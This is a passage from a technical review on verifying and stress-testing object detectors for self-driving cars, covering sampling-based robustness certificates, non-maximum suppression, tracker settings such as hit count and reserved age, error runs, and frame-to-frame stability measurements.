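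**Estimating the range of outputs.** The method first runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and records how far each output number moves from its original value. It then runs the network on 5,000 new copies and multiplies all the ranges by the smallest single factor that makes them contain the new outputs too. Suppose a score moves by at most 0.02 in the first batch and 0.022 in the second, and a box edge moves by at most 3 pixels in the first and 3.1 in the second. The factor is then 1.1, and the final ranges are 0.022 for the score and 3.3 pixels for the edge.

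Using one factor for all the network's outputs keeps the number of samples manageable. If more than 1% of all noisy copies needed a larger factor, the chance that 5,000 random copies included none of them would be below 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10²¹. This holds however many numbers the network outputs. Liu and colleagues calculate that setting a separate bound for each of the 25,200 boxes would take more than 11 million samples.

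**Checking NMS.** The method then looks for a "safe" box. A box is safe if it meets two conditions for every combination of outputs within the ranges:

- It has the right class, a score at or above the confidence threshold and a sufficient IoU with the true box.
- No box with an insufficient IoU can delete it. To do so, the other box would need the same class, an equal or higher score and enough overlap with the safe box.

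One safe box is enough to guarantee detection. If it is on the final list, the detector has found the object. If it is not, NMS must have deleted it in favour of another box on the list, which also has a sufficient IoU by the second condition.

In the example with A and B, suppose both scores can vary by 0.03 and the positions are fixed. B can then score higher than A, in which case NMS deletes A. If the required IoU is 0.7, neither box is safe, because B's IoU is only 0.6 and B can replace A. The method therefore cannot certify the object. If the required IoU is 0.5, both boxes are safe, because whichever one NMS keeps meets the requirement.

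For this check, the method calculates two values for each candidate box: the lowest IoU the box itself can have with the true box, and the lowest IoU of any box that could delete it. The smaller value is the candidate's guaranteed IoU. For A the values are 1 and 0.6, so the guaranteed IoU is 0.6. The method uses the optimisation program Gurobi to search for these minimum values, and avoids the division in the IoU formula in much the same way as Elboher and colleagues did. It discards most boxes early because they can never have the right class or a high enough score. The check takes an average of 4.9 seconds per object.

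The estimated ranges include combinations of outputs that the network never produces. For example, B's score may rise only when A's does, but the ranges also allow B's to rise alone. When the check fails, Gurobi returns a combination of outputs for which no box is safe. The method then uses samples to estimate how far this combination is from the network's real outputs. If the distance is large, the method cuts out the surrounding region and repeats the check. Liu and colleagues did this only once per object because every repetition weakens the guarantee. Refinement raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. An object that still fails receives no certificate, but this does not prove that it can disappear.

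The complete procedure uses 37,000 samples per object. If it succeeds, we can be at least 98% confident that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of the noisy copies.

### How the certificates held up

Liu and colleagues tested eight detectors, the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, on 100 images from COCO. They limited the noise to 1/255 and 2/255, or one and two brightness levels. They didn't use stronger noise because it made the detectors so fragile that a few samples were enough to find failures.

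They then checked the certificates with a million new noisy copies per object. At a required IoU of 0.5, between 98.6% and 100% of the certified objects were robust in this check, depending on the detector and the noise. Liu and colleagues call this share the certified robust accuracy. The method failed to certify between 2.7% and 14.8% of the objects that were robust in the check.

For the largest YOLO11 model and the weaker noise, the check found that 390 objects were robust and 137 were not. The published error rates imply that the method certified about 374 objects, of which about four were not robust. These four do not necessarily contradict the guarantee, which allows failures in up to 2% of noisy copies, or 20,000 in a million. An object could therefore fail the check many times and still be correctly certified.

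Despite the high accuracy, 137 objects (about a quarter of the total) had no robust detections. Some may be small or partly hidden objects that the detector misses even without noise. A certificate is useful only for objects that the detector already finds reliably.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the method to false alarms, where it must show that every final box has a sufficient IoU with some real object. They tested this on ten images, and no certified case failed. The two guarantees are separate, so a detector that reported many nonexistent pedestrians could still pass the test for disappearance.

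### What the remaining 2% refers to

The 2% is a share of the random noise patterns around one image, not of the frames in a drive. The next frame is generally not a noisy copy of this one, so the certificate gives no reason to expect the detector to find the stopped vehicle in 98% of the frames as the car approaches. The certificate also covers only one object at a time. The test images contained about five objects each, and if each object has a 98% guarantee, the detector is guaranteed to find all five in only 90% of the noisy copies.

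The certificate also does not cover the worst possible change. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others without any pattern, so much of its effect on the network cancels out, whereas an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. Liu and colleagues searched for such changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's gradients. At a required IoU of 0.5, the lowest IoU from the attack differed from their certified bound by an average of 0.42 to 0.53, depending on the detector and the noise limit. They report only the size of this gap, but it probably arises because the attack finds much worse images than random noise does. The gap was even larger for a baseline method that used a million random samples.

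The 98% confidence is a separate figure that refers to the samples used to issue the certificate. An unlucky set of samples can lead to a certificate for an object that should not have one. Engineers who run the method on 500 objects should allow for up to 10 such errors on average.

### Are these certificates sound?

Brückner and colleagues, whose IoUCert method gives formal proofs for smaller detectors, write that Liu and colleagues' method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". This criticism is correct if the property is that the detector finds the object in every permitted image, because a certified detector can still miss the object in some of them. But Liu and colleagues claim only that their result holds for most noisy images, with a stated confidence, and they acknowledge that sampling cannot give a deterministic guarantee.

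The disagreement is more direct for small networks. Liu and colleagues also present a version for these networks that uses formal bounds instead of samples, and they describe it as sound.

They argue for sampling mainly because of scale, estimating that even basic calculations with ranges could take more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO detector with images of 640 by 640 pixels. They also argue that high-probability robustness to ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise is acceptable in practice, and that demanding complete robustness often makes a network perform worse. Even IoUCert's largest images had only a twenty-fifth as many pixels as a 640 by 640 image. *LipSSD* (July 2026), a study of more robust detector designs, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

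Sampling does seem to be the only practical method for these detectors at present, but it doesn't require analyzing NMS. An engineer could run the whole pipeline, including NMS, on random noisy copies and check whether it finds the object. If the true success rate were below 98%, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be less than 0.98¹⁹⁴, or about 2%. So 194 successes in a row are enough for a guarantee of the same form as Liu and colleagues', that the pipeline finds the object in at least 98% of noisy copies, with 98% confidence.

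The additional 36,806 samples and the NMS check make the test stricter than its stated guarantee requires. The method must find a safe box for every combination of outputs in the estimated ranges, including many that no sample produced. This probably explains why certified objects failed so rarely in the check with a million copies. But a safety case that needs only the 98% figure can use the simple test, which takes far less computation.

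### Smoothing the detector

Sampling can also give a guarantee against worst-case changes if engineers replace the detector with a modified one. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this with median smoothing. The modified detector makes 2,000 copies of each image, adds strong random noise to each copy, removes most of the noise with a second network, and runs the original detector and NMS on every copy. It then takes the median of each box coordinate across the copies.

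The median changes only gradually when the image changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and let ε be the largest permitted change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For any change smaller than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old results:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so the ratio is 1.44 and the percentiles are about 7.5% and 92.5%.

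This removes the sudden jump in the example with A and B. Suppose the object is 100 pixels wide, with the right edge at 100 for A and 60 for B. If NMS keeps B in 5% of the noisy copies, both the median and the 7.5th percentile are 100, and no permitted change can move the edge of the smoothed box. If NMS keeps B in 30% of the copies, the median is still 100 but the 7.5th percentile is 60. The smoothed detector still outputs A for the original image, but the guaranteed IoU is only 0.6. In the second case, an average would put the edge at 88, which matches neither box.

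The method treats the detector and NMS as a single unit, so it does not need to analyse either. It must match boxes across the copies, because the number and order of boxes vary from copy to copy. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and group them by class and by area of the image. Grouping by class prevents a dog detected in only some copies from affecting the results for cars.

The modification reduced YOLOv3's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 48.7% to 32.0% on 5,000 COCO images, and the average precision guaranteed under attack was only 4.2%. Chiang and colleagues calculated this lower bound from five confidence thresholds, so it has the same drawback as ordinary average precision for a vehicle that runs with one threshold. The guarantee may also be very conservative, since an actual attack on the smoothed detector reduced its recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues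 acknowledge that the guaranteed precision is far below what real applications need.

The permitted changes are also small when they affect the whole image. In a 640 by 640 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, an equal change to every value can be only about a twelfth of a brightness level. The random noise in Liu and colleagues' weaker setting is typically about seven times as large by the same measure. Median smoothing covers every change within a small distance, whereas Liu and colleagues' method covers most random changes at a larger distance.

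The methods also differ in how much computation they need during operation. Liu and colleagues' 37,000 runs take place before deployment and do not change the detector. A smoothed detector needs 2,000 runs for every frame, or 60,000 runs per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

### Changing the suppression rule

NMS loses information when it deletes a box, but a different rule can avoid this. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) proposes "non-max-inclusion" for a detector that finds cars in lidar data. The algorithm starts like NMS, with the highest-scoring box and the boxes that overlap it heavily, but it outputs one larger box that encloses the whole group instead of deleting the others.

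With A and B, the enclosing box is A whichever score is higher, so the swap no longer matters. More generally, every box above the confidence threshold lies inside some final box. If a verifier can prove that one raw box always covers the object and always scores above the threshold, the final output must cover the object too. The verifier no longer needs to consider which boxes suppression might delete.

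A larger obstacle is that the rule makes boxes bigger. Boxes A, B and C around the stopped vehicle in the earlier table would produce a box of 116 by 86 pixels instead of 100 by 80, about 25% more area. The rule could also merge two cars that are close together. And a guarantee that the box covers the object doesn't guarantee a high IoU, because IoU falls as the box grows. Cheng therefore uses the rule only in a critical area near the vehicle, where a miss could lead directly to a collision, and keeps standard NMS elsewhere.

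Cheng's safety requirements for automated driving cover misses but not false alarms. Cheng notes that the priorities can be reversed for driver assistance. The driver can still react to an object that an emergency braking system misses, but unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision.

Other rules reduce a box's score without deleting it. Soft-NMS, an established variant, multiplies the score by a factor that gets smaller as the overlap with a higher-scoring box increases. Gilg and colleagues go further with IoU-aware calibration, which learns from data how likely a box is to be correct, given its score and its largest overlap with any higher-scoring box. On Faster R-CNN this gave a mean average precision of 41.4%, slightly better than standard NMS, and reduced the average error of the scores from 7.8 percentage points to 0.03. (An ordinary calibration step after NMS also brought the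 error down to 0.22.)

These rules soften the overlap cut-off, so a one-pixel change would not add or remove a box for the two neighbouring vehicles. The output still jumps when two scores change places, because only the lower-scoring box loses part of its score. With the soft-NMS setting that worked best in Gilg and colleagues' tests, an overlap of 0.6 reduces a score to about 17% of its value. In the original example, B's score falls from 0.78 to 0.13. After the swap, A's score falls from 0.77 to 0.13, and a confidence threshold of 0.25 then removes A, as standard NMS would. IoU-aware calibration also depends on data similar to what the vehicle will see, and Gilg and colleagues warn that it may work less well in much more crowded scenes.

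Engineers can also try to keep the scores from swapping order. A lead of 0.02 is secure if no permitted change to the image can move either score by 0.01 or more. *LipSSD* takes a step toward this by limiting how much an SSD detector's output can change for a given change in the image, but it does not claim to produce a certified detector.

### Detectors without suppression

Many recent detectors don't use NMS. Their training rewards only one box per object, so the network learns to give duplicates low scores. DETR introduced this approach in 2020. The YOLO family relied on NMS for much longer. *YOLO26* lists NMS as the post-processing step for designs from the first YOLO up to YOLOv9 in 2024, and describes YOLO26 as working without it.

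DETR learns to avoid duplicate detections well but not perfectly. When Gilg and colleagues added NMS to it, its mean average precision rose from 40.49% to 40.56%. The small gain suggests that few harmful duplicates were left, but the design does not rule them out.

Removing NMS also removes a step that attackers can slow down, which matters for a vehicle that must react in time. The work in standard NMS can grow with the square of the number of boxes, and attackers have exploited this with images that produce huge numbers of candidate boxes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks, warns that removing NMS may only move the delay to another part of the system. An attack called TrackFlood leaves the speed of YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR unchanged but slows the tracker that receives their boxes.

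A verifier for one of these detectors would not have to check which boxes can delete which, because the final list would contain every box above the confidence threshold. The network itself would still have to suppress duplicates. DETR-type detectors do this in attention layers, which are already hard to verify.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published formal proof for a modern multi-object detector that doesn't use NMS. A new version of the verification competition's property language supports nonlinear operations, which should make requirements involving IoU easier to state, but verifiers still have to solve the resulting problems. The simple test with 194 noisy copies would already work for YOLO26, because it needs only the images and the final boxes.

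## How does a tracker combine frames, and how many wrong frames does it take to matter?

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection and ignore brief false alarms, but it protects much less against error runs, which are unbroken series of frames with the same error on the same object. How long a run must be to cause trouble depends on the tracker's settings. Some trackers delete a track after one missed frame, while others keep it for 60. The length of a detector's error runs therefore usually matters more than its error rate.

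### From boxes to tracks

Most trackers for self-driving cars use tracking by detection, in which the detector processes each frame separately and the tracker links the results. A simple and influential example is SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking), published in 2016. According to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey of the field, SORT repeats these steps for every frame:

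1. Run the detector and discard boxes below the confidence threshold.
2. Predict where the box of each existing track should be in this frame.
3. Match the detections to the predicted boxes by IoU.
4. Correct each matched track with its detection.
5. Add one to the count of missed frames for each unmatched track, and delete the track if the count reaches a limit.
6. Start a new track for each unmatched detection.

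The matching step has to consider all the tracks together. Suppose two neighbouring vehicles have predicted boxes 100 pixels wide, one 54 pixels to the right of the other. The camera turns slightly, so the left vehicle appears 33 pixels further left than predicted and the right vehicle 29 pixels further left. The best single match, with an IoU of 0.60, is between the left track and the right vehicle's new box. If the tracker accepted it, only the left vehicle's new box would remain for the right track, with an IoU of 0.07. SORT instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total IoU. It chooses the correct pairs, whose IoUs of 0.50 and 0.55 add up to 1.05, compared with 0.67 for the wrong pairs.

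### Predicting and correcting with a Kalman filter

For each track, the Kalman filter stores a measure of uncertainty alongside the estimated position and velocity. To predict the next position, it adds the distance the object should cover in one frame:

predicted position = old position + velocity.

It then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new detection. Let V be the variance of the predicted position (the square of its typical error), and let M be the variance of the detector's position errors. The filter calculates

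gain = V / (V + M),

new position = predicted position + gain × (detected position − predicted position),

new variance = (1 − gain) × V.

Suppose a track places the centre of a car at 650 pixels, moving right by 4 pixels per frame, so the predicted position is 654. If V and M are both 16, the gain is 0.5. The detector reports the car at 662, which is 8 pixels beyond the prediction. The new position is therefore 654 + 0.5 × 8 = 658, and the new variance is 8. The filter corrects the velocity in the same way but with a separate gain. If that gain is 0.125, the velocity rises from 4 to 5 pixels per frame. The full filter does all this at once with matrices.

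Before the next frame, the variance rises again because the velocity is uncertain and the car may speed up or slow down. In this example, we can choose the other values so that the variance returns to exactly 16 before each frame.

If no detection matches the track, the filter predicts without correcting, and the uncertainty grows. With the same values, the standard deviation of the predicted position is 4 pixels one frame after the last detection and about 20 pixels ten frames after it. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a tracker for aerial video that accepts a detection only within a certain number of standard deviations of the prediction. Its search area therefore grows during a gap in detections, which makes it easier to find the lost vehicle but also easier to pick up a different one. The tracker stops tracking when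 the uncertainty passes a fixed limit.

The filter reduces random position errors by averaging them. In the example, the detector's typical error is 4 pixels (the square root of 16), and the track's is 2.8 pixels after the correction. But this works only if the errors in successive frames are independent. If the detector places every box 4 pixels too far to the right, the track will also settle 4 pixels too far to the right.

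### Creating and deleting tracks

SORT starts a track from one unmatched detection, but a vehicle should not brake for every box that appears once. Trackers therefore set a hit count (H), the number of frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker creates a confirmed track. They also set a reserved age (R), the number of frames the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection.

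Jia and colleagues cite a 2018 recommendation to set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, H is 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and R is 60 frames (2 seconds). They add that real systems usually use smaller values of both.

A high H delays the response to real objects. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds before confirmation, then needs another 33 metres to stop. The delay hardly matters if the stopped vehicle is 80 metres away. But if the vehicle comes into view only 35 metres ahead, the car has 31 metres left after the delay and hits it at about 19 km/h.

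The delay is longer if the detector misses the object in some frames. Jia and colleagues describe H as a number of frames of constant detection, so a single miss restarts the count. A missed frame can therefore matter much more for a new object than for one that already has a track. If the detector finds the object in 90% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, it takes an average of 9 frames to get six detections in a row. At 70% it takes 25 frames. At 50% it takes 126 frames, or more than four seconds, in which the car would travel 84 metres. A detector that works half the time could easily keep an existing track alive with R = 60, but it might not create the track until the car has reached the obstacle.

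With a high R, the tracker keeps tracks for objects that have gone. If a pedestrian leaves the road and the detector correctly stops reporting them, the track can remain for another two seconds. With these settings, six frames of the false "pedestrian" on the signpost would also be enough to create a track that lasts for 60 frames after the detections stop.

Even if R is long enough to keep a track alive through a gap in detections, the tracker may fail to match the object when it reappears. If the estimated velocity is wrong by 1 pixel per frame, the predicted box is 21 pixels from the object after a gap of 21 frames. For a distant vehicle 30 pixels wide, the IoU is then below 0.2, which is too low for many trackers to accept a match. Such a tracker treats the vehicle as a new object that must be confirmed again, while the old track continues as a phantom. Attackers can cause the same result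 in far fewer frames by moving a box instead of removing it.

Published settings for how long a tracker keeps a track without a detection differ widely. *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023) gives SORT's limit as one frame and explains that SORT ignores occlusions on the assumption that they are uncommon. With that limit, a single miss deletes a track in the version of the algorithm listed above. The driving software tested in *ADPerf* (2025) drops an obstacle after more than a second without a detection.

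A fixed R treats all misses alike, although a miss is much weaker evidence that an object is gone if the detector was unlikely to find it anyway. Suppose a tracker is 95% sure that a pedestrian exists. If the detector would normally find this pedestrian 90% of the time, one miss lowers the probability to 66%. If the pedestrian is behind a parked van and the detector would find them only 10% of the time, one miss lowers it only to 94%. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) builds a tracker whose probability of detection depends on which objects are hiding others. Such a tracker could keep hidden objects for a long time and still quickly delete false alarms in places the sensor can see clearly.

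### Using low-scoring boxes

In SORT, the confidence threshold removes weak boxes before the tracker can use them. But a weak box in exactly the place where the tracker expects an object is probably real. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, use these boxes in a second round of matching:

1. Divide the boxes into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, with a threshold of 0.6 by default.
2. Match the high-scoring boxes to the tracks.
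3. Match the low-scoring boxes to the tracks that are still unmatched.
4. Start new tracks from the unmatched high-scoring boxes, and discard the unmatched low-scoring ones.

Suppose the stopped vehicle's scores in five frames are 0.91, 0.55, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.72. With a threshold of 0.6, SORT would record three misses in a row. ByteTrack would record none if the boxes were in the right place.

On MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian videos, this raised the overall accuracy score (which drops with each miss, false alarm or identity switch) from SORT's 74.6 to 76.6. Identity switches, in which the tracker gives an object a different identity, fell from 291 to 159. The results also depended less on the exact threshold than SORT's did.

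In this design, the threshold decides only which boxes can start a track, and boxes that score below it can still extend one. If a small change to the image lowers a score from 0.7 to 0.5, a verifier that requires a score of 0.6 reports a failure, although an existing track may continue undisturbed. But a guarantee against false alarms above 0.6 is no longer enough, because weaker boxes in the background can prolong a phantom object even though they can't create one. The design also requires the detector to pass on its weak boxes. If the detector applies its own threshold of 0.25, as in Liu and colleagues' YOLO tests, a box with a score of 0.1 never reaches the tracker.

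ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames so that it can restore the object's identity later, but it leaves the object out of its output during that time. Jia and colleagues instead assume that a track stays in the output throughout its reserved age. The difference is large for a planner, because under ByteTrack's rule an object missed in even one frame can be absent from the planner's input. A statement that a tracker "survives" 30 missed frames could describe either behaviour, so an engineer needs to know which one it means.

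The results for pedestrians also don't carry over fully to driving. Zhang and colleagues report that the Kalman filter failed on BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, because the camera moves a lot and the annotated frames are far apart. They left the filter out. Matching objects by appearance instead of IoU in the first round reduced identity switches from 27,902 to 9,140. At 30 frames per second, objects move less between frames and are easier to predict, but a turning or bouncing camera can still make the filter's predictions wrong.

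### Why error runs matter more than the error rate

Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 10% of frames, and the tracker loses a track after nine misses in a row. The limit of nine comes from an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), in which a car approaches a stopped car.

If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in nine given frames is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 4%. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test, which ignores the order of errors, would give the two detectors the same result.

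A model with two states, "detected" and "missed", describes both cases. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, use such a model to simulate gaps in data about neighbouring vehicles, and they consider it probably more realistic than independent gaps. If the miss rate is ρ and the average run lasts b frames, then

chance that a miss follows a miss = 1 − 1/b,

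chance that a miss follows a detection = ρ / ((1 − ρ) × b).

With ρ = 0.1 and b = 10, these are 90% and about 1.1%. Errors rarely start, but at 30 frames per second they last a third of a second on average.

We can use the model to calculate how often a run of nine or more misses occurs while the car follows one vehicle continuously:

| Miss rate | Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average time between runs of nine or more |
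|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (independent) | 14 months |
| 10% | 90% | 8 seconds |
| 30% | 30% (independent) | 40 minutes |
| 2% | 95% | 50 seconds |

The detector in the last row loses the vehicle about 48 times as often as the one above it, even though it misses only one frame in 50 and the other misses almost one in three. A longer reserved age helps with persistent errors, but only gradually. For the detector in the second row, R = 60 would increase the average time between lost tracks from 8 seconds to 28 minutes, which is still far too short for a car.

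The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the detector mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of six in a row is one in a million. If each error instead has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, the chance is about 6%, so H = 6 gives little protection.

Errors can be expected to persist from frame to frame, because successive frames are almost the same image and a vehicle hidden behind a truck usually stays hidden for a while. How strongly they persist in practice has to be measured. Errors may also come at bad times. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that brief misses tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first.

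The two-state model is still a simplification, because it assumes that a miss is equally likely to continue however long the run of misses has lasted. A detector that cannot recognise an overturned lorry may miss it in every frame until the collision, which could not be predicted from an average run length.

### Gaps in simulated driving

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how such gaps affect a whole car. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception software with a list of the true objects. They then used the two-state model to remove objects from the list, for gaps averaging up to 10 seconds. In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second until both reached a red light.

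The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then stayed level. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Even when the list included the vehicle only a small part of the time, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Because the gaps were in the final list of objects, these tests measure how much the planner could tolerate without a tracker. A tracker that filled the short gaps would presumably have widened the difference between the effects of short and long gaps.

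The results differed in a test where a pedestrian crossed the road. The list included the pedestrian in every frame, but in some frames the system treated them as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, so it did not predict that they would step into the car's path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the fatal accident of an experimental self-driving car in March 2018. Frequent, very short errors were the easier kind to handle when the obstacle was already in the lane, but they were dangerous when the car had to predict where the obstacle was going.

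Loss of history also causes some failures after a gap in detections. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, made a leading car disappear from the simulated detections for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway. In 27.3% of runs, the following car hit it. The collisions happened after the leading car reappeared, because the braking controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 frames per second, 0.4 seconds is 12 frames, far below R = 60. A tracker that kept the old track through the gap would probably have prevented much of this delay.

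They also tried allowing emergency braking only after an obstacle had been present for three frames in a row, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the figures for normal driving seem inconsistent. The controller brakes when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. It braked in 6.1% of the normal runs, but the lowest time to collision reported for any of them was 1.6 seconds.

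When an obstacle reappeared in *ADPerf*, the software had no past positions for it, so it predicted the obstacle's path badly and had to keep revising its own plan. The replanning took so much computing time that the car "froze".

### Learning error runs from data

Researchers chose the error patterns in these experiments, but Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated them from real data in *PEM*. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes, and compared its output with the annotated objects. They fitted a separate two-state model for each combination of area around the car and one of four visibility levels, so a half-hidden car 40 metres away has different runs of errors from a fully visible one at 10 metres.

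They ran each scenario 500 times per sensor setup. With the errors of the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of trials. With the errors of the lidar, or of camera, lidar and radar together, it never did. All three setups detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the software did not foresee the collision. Counting runs of consecutive errors would not have revealed this, or any other persistent position error that a Kalman filter cannot average out. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes other models that account for persistent errors by predicting each position error from the previous one.

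The learned model omits false alarms. It also relies on annotations that are half a second apart, so it cannot show runs of a few camera frames, which decide whether a tracker with H = 6 confirms an object.

Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, give the clearest comparison of random and persistent misses at a similar rate. They simulated a junction in Singapore where the traffic lights respond to vehicles that passing self-driving cars detect. With perfect detection, the average delay per vehicle was 58.1 seconds. Random misses, at rates measured for a real lidar detector, raised it to 63.6 seconds. When a trained model also reproduced the pattern of the misses, including vehicles hidden behind trucks for long periods, the delay was 76.8 seconds, although the average number of detected vehicles was similar.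 The realistic pattern added more than three times as much delay as the random one. Part of this effect comes from where the misses occur rather than how long they last, since they make whole areas of road appear empty.

Even a long run of wrong frames is not always dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a nuScenes scene in which a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding a collision by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. A gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared, would also have avoided the collision.

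## How stable are detectors from one frame to the next?

Object detectors often give different results for video frames that look almost the same to a person. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) found that detectors' mean average precision fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points when they were scored on the worst similar frame within about a third of a second instead of on a single given frame. Better training reduces this instability but does not remove it. A proof about one frame does not rule it out either, because the next frame usually lies far outside the set of images that the proof covers.

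### Flicker, drift and class switching

Frame-to-frame robustness is how stable a detector's output on one object is across successive frames. A robust detector keeps reporting the object, keeps giving it the same class, and moves the box as the object moves.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. In flicker, the detector briefly misses an object that is still visible. *Albireo* (2026), which presents an energy-saving video detection system, lists partial occlusion, motion blur, and changes in lighting and scale as causes. In drift, the box moves or changes size relative to the object. In class switching, the label changes, for example from "car" to "truck" and back. An early measure, in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016), covered interruptions and errors in the box's centre, size and shape, but not the label.

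Drift is measured relative to the object because the box should move when the object does. Suppose the centre of a car moves from 650 to 654 pixels. If the centre of the box moves from 652 to 656, it is 2 pixels too far right both times and has not drifted. If it moves from 652 to 650, it is at most 4 pixels off in either frame, but the car appears to be moving left when it is moving right.

### One-pixel shifts

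The first systematic measurements used classifiers and artificial shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks on 1,000 images each. When they cropped a square from each photograph and shifted the crop by one pixel, the predicted label changed for 5% to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for up to about 30%. The 5% to 14% range is probably more relevant to a real camera, because the networks had not been trained on small pictures with black surrounds. In both tests the shift was fixed in advance rather than found by searching for the worst change.

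Azulay and Weiss trace the problem to the way networks shrink an image from layer to layer. Suppose a layer responds strongly only where a wheel is exactly centred, and the next step keeps only the even-numbered positions. The response survives if the wheel is at position 10 but disappears if it is at position 11. One of the networks shrinks the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees an unchanged result for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

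Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, extended the test to detectors. They placed each COCO image at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction, and searched for the combination of positions that gave the best or worst average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | Original position | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7% | 53.9% | 59.0% |
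| Faster R-CNN | 59.0% | 55.7% | 62.1% |
| CenterNet | 53.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Some individual objects change more than these averages. In one photograph, a one-pixel shift changed an animal's label from elephant to cow. The figures are for the final boxes, so they include any jumps that NMS adds.

Blurring the network's feature maps before each downsampling step reduced the gap between best and worst for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Max pooling is one cause of the instability. Brückner and colleagues used average pooling instead, which made their detectors easier to verify and may also have made them steadier.

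### Neighbouring video frames

Real video also contains changes in viewpoint, posture and lighting. Shankar and colleagues took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before and after it. Four people reviewed the pairs and discarded about a fifth of them, because the images differed visibly or had wrong labels. For the 1,109 videos with suitable box annotations, the researchers then replaced each original frame with the similar frame on which the detector did worst:

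| Detector | Original frame | Worst similar frame | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, smaller network | 62.8% | 48.8% | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, larger network | 63.1% | 50.6% | 12.5 |
| R-FCN (on a subset of the videos) | 79.4% | 63.7% | 15.7 |

When they ignored the class labels, the drops were still between 10.6 and 12.4 points. Missing or misplaced boxes therefore seem to account for most of the instability.

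The test picks the worst of about 21 frames, so a drop of 14 points does not mean that the detector fails in an extra 14% of frames. If a detector failed independently in 1% of frames, about 19% of such groups would contain a failure. Gu and colleagues measured average results at a fixed distance in time and found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers. Neither result shows whether the bad frames were isolated or came in the long runs that cause a tracker to fail.

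### Measurements of newer detectors

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, compared 11 detectors for self-driving cars, ten of which use only lidar. Their Stability Index compares the detector's outputs for one object in two consecutive frames, after allowing for the object's real movement:

stability = confidence × (position + size + heading) / 3.

The confidence term is 1 minus the change in score, as a fraction of the detector's usual range of scores. The position, size and heading terms are IoUs, each calculated as if only that property had changed. If a box slides 30 centimetres along a 4.5-metre car, the position term is (4.5 − 0.3) / (4.5 + 0.3) = 0.875. If the size and heading stay the same, their terms are both 1, and the average of the three terms is 0.96. If the score also falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on a range of 0.9, the confidence term is 0.67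 and the index is 0.67 × 0.96 = 0.64.

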